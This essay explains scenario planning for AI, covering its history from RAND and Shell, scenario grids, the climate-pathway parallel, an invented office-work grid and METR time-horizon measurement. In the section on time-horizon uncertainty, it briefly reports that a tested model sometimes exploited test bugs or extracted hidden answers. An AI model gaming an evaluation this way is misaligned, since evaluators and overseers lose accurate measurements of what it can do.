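# Scenario planning for AI: separating the path of capabilities from the response of society

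## What scenario planning is and how it differs from forecasting

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can predict the future with confidence. Planners describe several plausible futures that differ in important ways, then ask how each option would turn out in each future. American military strategists used the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in business in the 1970s. Companies and researchers have since applied it to climate change, energy and artificial intelligence (AI), and governments, including the UK's, have published their own AI scenarios.

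Planners who apply the method to AI are uncertain about both the capability trajectory, meaning how the abilities of the most advanced AI systems change over time, and the societal response, meaning what people, firms, governments and AI developers do about AI. A ministry drafting a law or a company deciding whether to retrain its staff needs a view on both.

### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

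Writers on scenario planning admit that they use its terms loosely. *Defining scenario* (2018) repeats a complaint from 1991 that few techniques in futures studies have caused as much confusion. Some of the confusion is about the method's name. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) points out that writing the stories is only one part of scenario planning, and that the larger part is the surrounding study of the future.

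*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions developed to inform decisions under uncertainty. A scenario covers many features of the future at once and must be internally consistent, but it deliberately leaves out detail. Because a single scenario cannot represent uncertainty, most exercises use between two and seven. Presenting a scenario implies less confidence than making a forecast, but planners must still think the scenario likely enough to be worth the time spent considering it.

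A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is or what value a quantity will take. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, often made by extending a trend or running a model, and the person making it need not judge whether those assumptions will hold. A conditional forecast is a forecaster's judgment about an outcome if a stated condition holds. The last two are not sharply distinct, since some projections also include a confidence level. The practical difference is that a conditional forecaster fixes one condition and uses judgment about everything else.

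One example can take all four forms. It uses the task time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate (here, 50%). A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. All the numbers are invented.

| Form | The same subject in that form |
|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 60% chance that the longest time horizon of any AI system will be at least 16 working weeks by the end of 2028. |
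| Projection | If the horizon is one working week at the end of 2026 and doubles every six months, it will reach 16 working weeks at the end of 2028. |
| Conditional forecast | If the United States and China both cap the computing power for training new models from mid-2027, there is a 35% chance that the horizon will be at least 16 working weeks by the end of 2028. |
| Scenario | At the end of 2028 AI systems can carry out software projects of 16 working weeks. Large firms have stopped hiring junior programmers. Small firms still do not trust the systems with customers' data, and several governments demand an outside audit before a new model goes on sale. |

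At the end of 2028, anyone can check the forecast against what happened. The conditional forecast can be checked only if both countries impose the cap. The projection's arithmetic is correct whatever happens, because four doublings turn one week into 16, so any dispute is about its assumptions. The scenario can't be scored this way. Its author has not said how probable it is, and planners disagree about whether authors should. It is useful for the questions it raises about a particular decision, such as whether a university should keep expanding its programming courses.

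### From RAND to Shell

The word "scenario" came from theatre and film, where it means a brief outline of a plot. In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts, mainly at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, ran exercises in which participants had to respond to an imagined international crisis, and they called the sketch of the crisis a scenario. The best-known of these analysts was Herman Kahn. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* dates Kahn's public fame to the 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, after which Kahn left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute.

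The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as the escalation of a small war into a large one. Following the sequence step by step shows the analyst the branching points, where someone's choice sends events one way or another. The text answers the objection that scenarios may be divorced from reality by arguing that analysts don't use them to predict, and that critics can't be sure what the future will look like. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help analysts judge which scenarios are useful.

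Companies began using scenario planning in the late 1960s (Fosbrook, 2017, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*). The most influential was Shell, where the planner Pierre Wack worked with Edward Newland. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explained why Shell wanted something other than better forecasts. Forecasts are right much of the time because the world often carries on as before, so managers come to rely on them. But they fail at major turning points, when companies need them most. For example, in the summer of 1981 the median of five prominent forecasts for US economic growth in 1982 was 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

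Wack's first attempt at scenarios did not work. Planners at Shell's French subsidiary built four futures by combining two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The exercise produced only simplistic, conflicting strategies and did not help Shell's managers choose among them.

One benefit of studying those uncertainties closely was finding that some were much less uncertain than they looked. Wack called these "predetermined elements," events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people can know that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. The rest are critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose future value is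 unknown.

For oil, the planners looked for predetermined elements by asking what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would begin to fall within about five years, so Iran would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. No producer had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money. By 1973 Wack's team had concluded that a steep price rise was coming whatever else happened. They did not know when it would come, how large it would be, or how governments would react. In the 1973 scenarios they therefore took the shock as given and varied the reaction, with some governments leaving the adjustment to markets and others intervening heavily.

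Wack's distinction between predetermined elements and uncertainties is hard to apply. A predetermined element is a forecast made with near certainty, and because it appears in every scenario, a mistake in it damages them all. Shell's planners made a mild mistake of this kind in 1972. The scenarios they thought most likely all placed the disruption in 1975, when an agreement on oil prices was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Later planners have mostly concentrated on the uncertainties, and Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, find that predetermined elements have received little attention. For AI, a data centre already under construction might count as a predetermined element, but what employers will do with its computing power plainly would not.

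The account of Shell's success also comes largely from the people who produced the scenarios. Even by Wack's account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and the last doubters were convinced only when the oil embargo began. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions.

### Three ways to build a scenario set

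Wack's French exercise is an early example of a design that is now very common. The planner picks two variables, takes the two extremes of each, and combines them to get four scenarios. The design is appealing because a person can hold four futures in mind and compare a plan across all of them.

Planners can also include intermediate cases between the extremes. In early 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, reviewed scenario planning methods and built a grid of nine scenarios from two variables. The first was the timeline to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that match or surpass people in all cognitive domains), with three cases taken from the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. The second was how hard it will be to make AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases taken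 from the AI developer Anthropic. Combining the variables can change the conclusion. For example, someone might prefer the 20-year timeline to the five-year one when considering timelines alone, but prefer AGI sooner if safety proves easy.

The weakness of a two-axis scenario grid is the choice of axes. Two variables leave out nearly everything else, and the right two depend on who is planning. Whether international safety standards will exist is an uncertainty for a small company, but a government that can negotiate them partly controls the outcome. That makes the standards a poor axis for that government's grid, which is supposed to test the government's choices.

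Morphological analysis allows more variables. The planner lists them, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination, and removes those that make no sense. The number of combinations grows quickly. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law, which Convergence Analysis reviewed, used only five variables. Four had three values each (which input drives progress, how fast development goes, what the systems can do, and how many developers lead), and the fifth, covering who the developers are and whether they compete, had six. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield took most of the variables one at a time instead of assessing every combination, which loses the combined effects that are the reason for crossing variables. Convergence Analysis puts the limit of unaided reasoning at around four to six variables.

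Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went far past that limit. They used 14 variables, from the speed of technical progress to the strength of international governance. Four of the variables have four values and ten have three, so the number of combinations is 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544. (The paper counts 47 values in all, but the multiplication uses 46.)

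The planner can manage this many combinations only by checking pairs of values rather than whole combinations. With 46 values across 14 variables, there are 981 pairs to check. Suppose the planner decides that a single actor cannot monopolise AI if advanced AI is widely available. Ruling out that pair removes every combination that contains it, about 1.26 million or a twelfth of the total. A few dozen such exclusions can greatly reduce the number of combinations, but those that remain may still be incoherent, because three values can conflict even when every two of them are compatible.

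In practice, Kilian and colleagues relied more on opinion than on logic. They asked specialists to rate the impact and the likelihood of each value, and received 42 and 79 completed surveys respectively. They then averaged the ratings for each pair and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores. This produced four scenarios, with names such as "balancing act" and "emergence". Convergence Analysis objects that the scenarios can be no better as predictions than the expert opinions behind them. Two developments can also have similar scores for impact and likelihood without belonging in the same future, so the coherence of the final stories depends a good deal on the people who wrote them.

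Writing scenarios as detailed storylines goes back to Kahn. The author starts from the present and writes down what happens next, year by year or even month by month, until the world reaches some end point. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) describes how Wack and Ian Wilson, a planner at General Electric, moved corporate practice away from this by replacing Kahn's sequence of events with alternative end states, whatever the route to them. Both kinds of scenario are still used in AI. Convergence Analysis's research agenda of April 2024 applies the word "scenario" to anything from a path that specifies each year's events to a broad type of outcome.

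Writing out the whole sequence forces the author to work out details that could be skipped in a grid. For example, if an AI system takes over most of a company's research in March, the author has to decide who knows about it in April and what they do. The drawback, according to the Hudson Institute's text, is that a scenario may be of little or no use for the possibilities it does not focus on. To turn a single storyline into a scenario set, the author also has to go back to a branching point and write the other branch.

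### Why planners turned to scenarios for AI

Convergence Analysis began its case for scenarios with the poor state of AI forecasting at the time. It drew on a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, who warned against treating the answers as a reliable guide. Respondents disagreed so widely that few could be close to the truth. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question, which affected even the average.

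Skilled forecasters did not do much better. An analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its AI forecasts only narrowly beat chance, though a separate analysis of other AI questions found better results. The review gives a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. One likely reason for the weak results is that forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, and for many questions about advanced AI there are no similar events.

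In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, spent months debating the risk that AI would cause human extinction. The specialists began with much higher estimates, and the two groups' estimates did not converge.

These results are dated and a poor guide to how well anyone forecasts AI today, but the disagreement has lasted. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces a dispute between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to their different expectations of what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would leave time to correct mistakes. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, which would make permanent control impossible. A plan based on either forecast could go badly wrong if the other is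 right.

That is a good reason to test a plan against both futures, but it is not evidence that people who use scenarios make better decisions. Planners also still need forecasts. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, because few strategies will work in every scenario. If one strategy does well when progress is slow and another does well when it is fast, the scenarios show that the decision depends on the speed of progress, but the planner still has to estimate which speed is more likely.

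## Why capability and response should be separate questions

A planner who knew exactly how fast AI would improve still could not say how things would turn out. Two countries with access to the same systems could end the decade with very different job markets, depending on what they did in the meantime. The case for treating the capability trajectory and the societal response as separate questions has four premises:

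1. Outcomes depend on both the trajectory and the response.
2. Different evidence bears on each.
3. Different people can influence each.
4. When a scenario fixes both at once, its readers cannot tell which of them produced the outcome.

AI capabilities and society's response can each change the other, but a planner can still ask about them one at a time.

### Testing the premises

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and objects that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice of the kind Anthropic has in mind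 will be enough for superintelligence. One could take this objection further and argue that above some level of capability, perhaps no available response leads to a tolerable result, so the outcome depends only on the trajectory of capabilities and not on how society responds. That may be true, but planners need to compare several responses to the same trajectory to find out, because if they never vary the response, they are assuming that it makes no difference.

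Evidence about the capability trajectory comes mostly from tests and developers' records. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* concludes from test results alone that progress accelerated in 2024. Evidence about society's response comes from sources such as hiring records, school timetables and draft laws. Even when a system's task time horizon reaches one working week, a manager still has to decide whether to give it a week's work.

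Some evidence bears on both questions, so they are harder to separate than they sound. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down. Anyone who extrapolated them as a purely technical trend would be making a political forecast, without noticing, that developers won't coordinate. It helps to ask whose decisions could change any such figure.

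OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that in September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. No school or town council could have done that. They can only decide what to do about the systems that exist. The two questions overlap, however, because a developer's voluntary limit is a form of governance, and so part of the societal response, but OpenAI's pause also acted directly on the trajectory of capabilities. Large governments can do something similar by restricting computing power. Still, few organisations can influence both the trajectory and the response, and nearly everyone else can only prepare for the trajectory.

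### A grid for entry-level office work

Published AI scenarios often combine the path of capabilities and society's response in one story. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has published two detailed futures, which it describes as shaped both by people's choices and by the systems they choose to build. A reader who prefers one future cannot easily tell whether the systems or the choices make it better. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, partly separates capabilities from response. Its five core scenarios vary in the pace of progress and in whether one actor or many develop advanced AI. Each has two endings, so readers can compare two outcomes from the same starting point.

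In symbols, the outcome is

Y = f(C, R, X)

where C is the capability trajectory, R is the societal response, and X is everything else that matters, such as interest rates or the number of people leaving university. To find what the response contributes, the planner changes R and holds C and X still:

effect of preparing = f(C, prepared, X) − f(C, unprepared, X)

Suppose a country wants to know what will happen to entry-level office work by 2030. AI capabilities could stall at roughly their level at the end of 2026, continue to improve at about the recent pace, or accelerate clearly beyond that pace. The country counts as prepared if, by the end of 2027, its government subsidises trainee posts and pays income support to young people who can't find work. Each cell shows the number of entry-level office vacancies in 2030, with 2026 set at 100. All the numbers and stories are invented.

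| Trajectory | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | **75.** Employers cut trainee posts in 2027, expecting better systems that never arrive. By 2030 they cannot find staff with three years' experience. | **95.** Subsidies keep most trainee posts open. Some of the money goes to employers who would have hired anyway. |
| Continue | **60.** AI does most routine drafting and scheduling. Firms keep their senior staff and hire few juniors, so graduates compete for the remaining posts. | **85.** Trainees learn by checking the systems' work. The subsidy is expensive, and employers lobby to make it permanent. |
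| Accelerate | **30.** Senior office jobs are disappearing too, so the few juniors have nothing to be promoted to. Many young people have no income. | **40.** Many trainees finish their training after the job has gone. Income support helps them more than the training does. |

The grid defines "prepared" by what the government does, because defining it by outcomes would make the comparison worthless. If "prepared" meant that young people had kept their jobs, every cell in that column would describe a good outcome by definition.

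Firms could go on installing the systems of 2026 for years after capabilities stall, so the stall cells need filling in, even though they are the ones planners are most tempted to leave blank. Firms can also act on an expectation that turns out to be wrong. In the unprepared stall cell, the damage comes from cutting the training of people whom employers later need. If capabilities accelerate in a prepared country, the problem is that the government has carried out a plan suited to slower change.

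Now suppose that an author writes only two scenarios, one with acceleration and no preparation (30) and one in which the trend continues and the country prepares (85). The outcomes differ by 55 points, but the share due to preparation depends on which change comes first. Starting from the worse scenario, preparing first adds 10 points, and the slower trajectory then adds 45. Changing the trajectory first adds 30, and preparing then adds 25. Readers can't work out either split from the two scenarios alone, because each depends on a scenario that the author left out.

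Preparation contributed 10 points in one order and 25 in the other, so even the full grid gives no single answer to which cause produced the outcome. The fourth premise therefore shouldn't include a percentage for each cause. A critic could use this against the whole argument, but the government needs to know what preparing would add on each trajectory, not each cause's share of the outcome. The grid shows that preparing would add 20 points in a stall, 25 if the trend continues and 10 if it accelerates.

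Another factor, such as a recession in 2029, could lower all six numbers by more than the difference between the columns. The comparison is fair only if the economy is the same in every cell, so a careful planner would fill in the grid once for a healthy economy and again for a recession. The grid also leaves out any effect of the trajectory on preparation. A government that saw AI stalling in 2028 might well cancel its subsidies.

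### Levers and uncertainties

The legislature voting on the trainee subsidy can choose between the grid's columns but not its rows, so it can treat the columns as a lever and the rows as an uncertainty. It compares the two columns in each row and asks whether the gain is worth the cost. If it requires a gain of at least 15 points, the scheme meets that threshold if capabilities stall or continue on trend, but not if they accelerate. The vote then depends on how seriously legislators take the possibility of acceleration.

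For a college that trains office administrators, the same subsidy is an uncertainty. The college can't vote on the scheme, and it may have to set its 2028 intake before the vote. All six cells are futures that might happen to it. The grid doesn't include the choices it controls, such as how many places to offer and whether to include work placements, so it has to ask how each option would do in each cell. A large intake with placements might do well in the two prepared cells where trainee posts survive, but leave graduates without jobs in the others.

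Even the legislature controls less than it appears to in the grid. It can offer a subsidy, but employers decide whether to take it up. A better grid would treat the subsidy as the legislature's choice and the employers' reaction as a separate uncertainty. Developers likewise have limited control over the trajectory. OpenAI could pause its own training, but it complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

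When scenarios serve one decision maker, their writers can set out that person's options against the possible states of the world, as Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) point out in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*. Climate scenarios have many users, from city planners to treaty negotiators, so their writers have to keep them flexible enough for different policy questions. Public AI scenarios have the same problem, because a response that one reader can choose may be outside another's control.

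### How climate researchers separated the two

Climate researchers rebuilt their scenarios around this kind of separation. According to *Alternative futures of a warming world* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2010), the scenarios previously used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, usually assumed that no one would try to limit climate change. Moss, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) add in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* that the old research process, in which scientists took the problem one stage at a time, had slowed the exchange of information between physical, biological and social scientists.

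The new process took three years to develop, and more than 150 researchers attended one meeting in the Netherlands in 2007. They began with radiative forcing, which is roughly the extra energy the atmosphere retains compared with pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases, airborne particles and land use all affect it. The researchers chose four published paths, called representative concentration pathways, which lead to about 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 W/m² by 2100.

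*The next generation of scenarios for climate change*, from GFDL, a US government climate laboratory, describes a plan in which climate modellers would use the concentration pathways to project future climates while other researchers wrote new socioeconomic scenarios. The two groups would combine their results later. The socioeconomic work eventually produced five "shared socioeconomic pathways" (SSPs), which describe how population, the economy, technology and institutions might develop.

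Both sets are incomplete by design. A concentration pathway doesn't specify what kind of society produced it, because many different human futures could lead to the same forcing. A socioeconomic pathway describes a counterfactual society with no climate damage and no climate policy, which researchers use as a baseline for measuring the effects of both.

In a companion paper to Kriegler's, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) arranged the two sets as a matrix, with forcing levels on one axis and socioeconomic pathways on the other. Most societies need climate policy to reach a low level of forcing, but the forcing level specifies only the target. Kriegler and colleagues therefore added a third axis of "shared climate policy assumptions", which cover the goals of policy, the measures used to reach them (such as a carbon tax or an international fund for adaptation) and the obstacles, such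 as countries that stay outside an agreement. The assumptions leave out the emissions target because the forcing level already contains it.

Kriegler and colleagues also had to decide which policies belong to the background society and which belong to the response. Their test is whether a government would adopt the policy, at the same strength, in a world without climate policy. A renewable energy standard adopted for energy security goes into the socioeconomic pathway, and any later tightening to cut emissions goes into the policy assumptions. They admit that some cases will need ad hoc judgment. Existing climate policies are also hard to classify, because a reference case without Europe's carbon price would already differ from the real world.

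Both points apply to the office-work grid. If the government would have subsidised trainees anyway to reduce youth unemployment, that subsidy belongs in X, and only any increase made because of AI counts as the response. An "unprepared" country in 2030 still has whatever AI laws it had in 2026.

The parallel design let researchers reuse one library of climate simulations with many different scenarios for society. By 2020 more than 700 studies had combined the two kinds of pathway. Some of the results would have been hard to get any other way. In one set of projections, the number of people exposed to several climate risks at once roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again by 3°C. The socioeconomic pathway mattered even more than the warming for people vulnerable to poverty, whose exposure was 8 to 32 times greater in the least cooperative pathway than in the most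 sustainable one.

Some cells of the matrix turned out to be empty. In *Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C*, Rogelj, Popp and colleagues (2018) asked teams with six computer models of the economy, energy and land use to reach 1.9 W/m² by 2100, though not every team tried every pathway. That level gives about a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C in that year.

| Socioeconomic pathway | Models that reached 1.9 W/m² |
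|---|---|
| SSP1: green growth | 6 of 6 |
| SSP2: historical patterns continue | 4 of 6 |
| SSP3: regional rivalry | None |
| SSP4: deep inequality | 1 of 3 |
| SSP5: growth powered by fossil fuels | 2 of 4 |

Carbon Brief's *New scenarios show how the world could limit warming to 1.5C* describes SSP3 as a world of resurgent nationalism with little international cooperation, and the models had already failed to reach even 2.6 W/m² there. In SSP4, the obstacles included weak control of emissions from land in developing countries. At the high end, several models could reach 8.5 W/m² only in SSP5. So the two axes are separate questions but not independent, and researchers had to check which combinations made sense, though many studies used unlikely ones anyway.

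An empty cell means that an outcome was infeasible in the models, but Rogelj and colleagues warn that it may still be possible in reality. They note that the cost of renewable energy fell faster than in even the more optimistic scenarios from 20 years earlier. They also assumed less effective near-term climate policy in the other four pathways than in SSP1, so it is hard to say how much of the failure in SSP3 was due to the society and how much to the policy. The average carbon price needed to reach 1.9 W/m² was about $50 to $165 per tonne in SSP2 and 35–65% lower in SSP1, but that gap reflects differences in both society and policy. Researchers can use the framework to separate the two effects, but they would need to run extra cases.

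### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Climate researchers all mean the same thing by a radiative forcing of 4.5 W/m², but AI capability has no comparable measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of it has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of heating. Existing measures track something related to capability, but they may badly distort the size of improvements.

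Developers are looking for a common measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the company's recent models below 0.8. Pachocki lists several weaknesses, including that developers use different test data. Microsoft's AI chief similarly objects in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that different developers' scores are not directly comparable.

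Anyone labeling the rows of a grid faces a more serious problem. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They compare four OpenAI models on pretraining loss (Pachocki's measure) and on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of overall capability, where higher is better.

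| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have equal loss but differ greatly in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 is by far the most capable.

Different measures can put the same period on different trajectories. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. By perplexity, that period looks close to a stall. Epoch AI's index, which covers much of the same period, shows a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and the task time horizon shows a 40% acceleration that October. Anyone who builds a grid for AI therefore has to name the measure that defines its rows. For office work, a time horizon on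 office tasks would be more useful than any general score.

AI scenarios also differ from climate scenarios in how much time there is to produce them. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out the latest climate scenarios, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) note that the previous round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the first scenario data to the final climate simulations. By then, several of the projected years had passed. A delay like that is a nuisance in a study that runs to 2100, but it would be longer than the whole period covered by a question about AI in 2030 asked at the end of 2026.

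Van Vuuren and colleagues still assume that climate change does no damage to the societies in their scenarios, and leave other teams to add the damage afterwards. They note that this assumption matters most when warming is high. A similar assumption about AI could matter much sooner, because developers already use AI to build its successors.

Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2024) that AI could affect every driver in these climate scenarios and could quickly make today's versions obsolete.

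## What it means for AI trends to continue, accelerate or stall

To define "stall", "continue" and "accelerate" for the rows of a grid, the planner has to choose a measure, such as computing power, spending, benchmark scores or the task time horizon. The planner also has to decide what about that measure would stay constant: its level, the amount it gains each year, or the time it takes to double.

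*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew by nine hours in six months, which is also two doublings. If it stays constant, it will still be 12 hours at the end of 2029, 46 months after February 2026. If it gains nine hours every six months, it will be 81 hours, and if it doubles every three months, it will be about 500,000 hours. Someone who predicted either of the last two figures could say that they expected the trend to continue.

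The time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. That is a good reason to define the paths by doubling time. The trend continues if the doubling time stays about the same, accelerates if it shortens, and slows if it lengthens. Capabilities stall if the time horizon stops rising.

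### Inputs, scores and abilities

The computing power used to train the most advanced models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, according to the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). More computing power has predictably produced better models, but this past pattern is not guaranteed to hold. Developers could keep quadrupling their computing power and get smaller improvements each time.

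It can also go the other way. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, and together with four times as much computing power it makes about 11 times a year. If computing power stopped growing but methods kept improving, the 2.8 would remain. On a logarithmic scale that is about 43% of the old pace, so the result would be a slowdown, not a stall. (This assumes that methods would improve as fast without more computing power for experiments, which Hobbs and colleagues consider uncertain.)

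Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Later models will hardly improve on that score, however capable they are. The same model scored 62.7% with the test's standard software instead of OpenAI's own, so a change of setup can look like a change of ability.

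Epoch AI's index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks, and steady exponential progress appears on it as a steady gain in points. The index can still hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads on software engineering, 167 to 164.

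### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One can write it as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 1, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. A 12-hour horizon is therefore no reason to leave an agent alone for 12 hours with something important.

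An agent with a 12-hour time horizon usually works for much less than 12 hours, since agents tend to finish tasks much faster than people. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks vary. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

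METR's human testers know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff, who would often need less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and software can score the results. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks like these are so unrealistic that the horizon says almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far as a criticism of the horizon's trend over time, but it is a fair warning about its level. METR itself found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

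The level of the time horizon is uncertain even for METR's own tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. In March, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in the set, none longer than 30 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or extracted hidden answers, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

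The growth rate looks more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

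Each doubling of AI time horizons may not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Carrying 12 hours forward to 2029

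If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it is H₀ × 2^(m/d). The table below shows the horizon at the end of 2029, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. The last column assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Assumption | Doublings | 50% horizon | As full-time work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0 | 12 hours | A day and a half |
| Doubling every 14 months | 3.3 | 117 hours | Three weeks |
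| Doubling every 7 months | 6.6 | about 1,140 hours | Seven months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 11.5 | about 35,000 hours | 17 years |

Which row counts as continuation depends on the doubling time taken as the trend. Hobbs and colleagues use a long-run figure of seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's plot as showing a doubling every four months. A planner who takes seven months as the trend would call 1,140 hours continuation, but one who takes four months would call it a sharp slowdown. They may disagree only about how many years of data to use.

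Small differences in the doubling time have large effects over four years. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A 12-hour time horizon that doubles every 109 days reaches about 88,000 hours by the end of 2029, while one that doubles every 89 days reaches about 650,000. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours becomes roughly 480 to 6,300 hours by then.

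A later figure than February's would not make the table more reliable, even though February's is old by the standards of AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the second half of its title, the update describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

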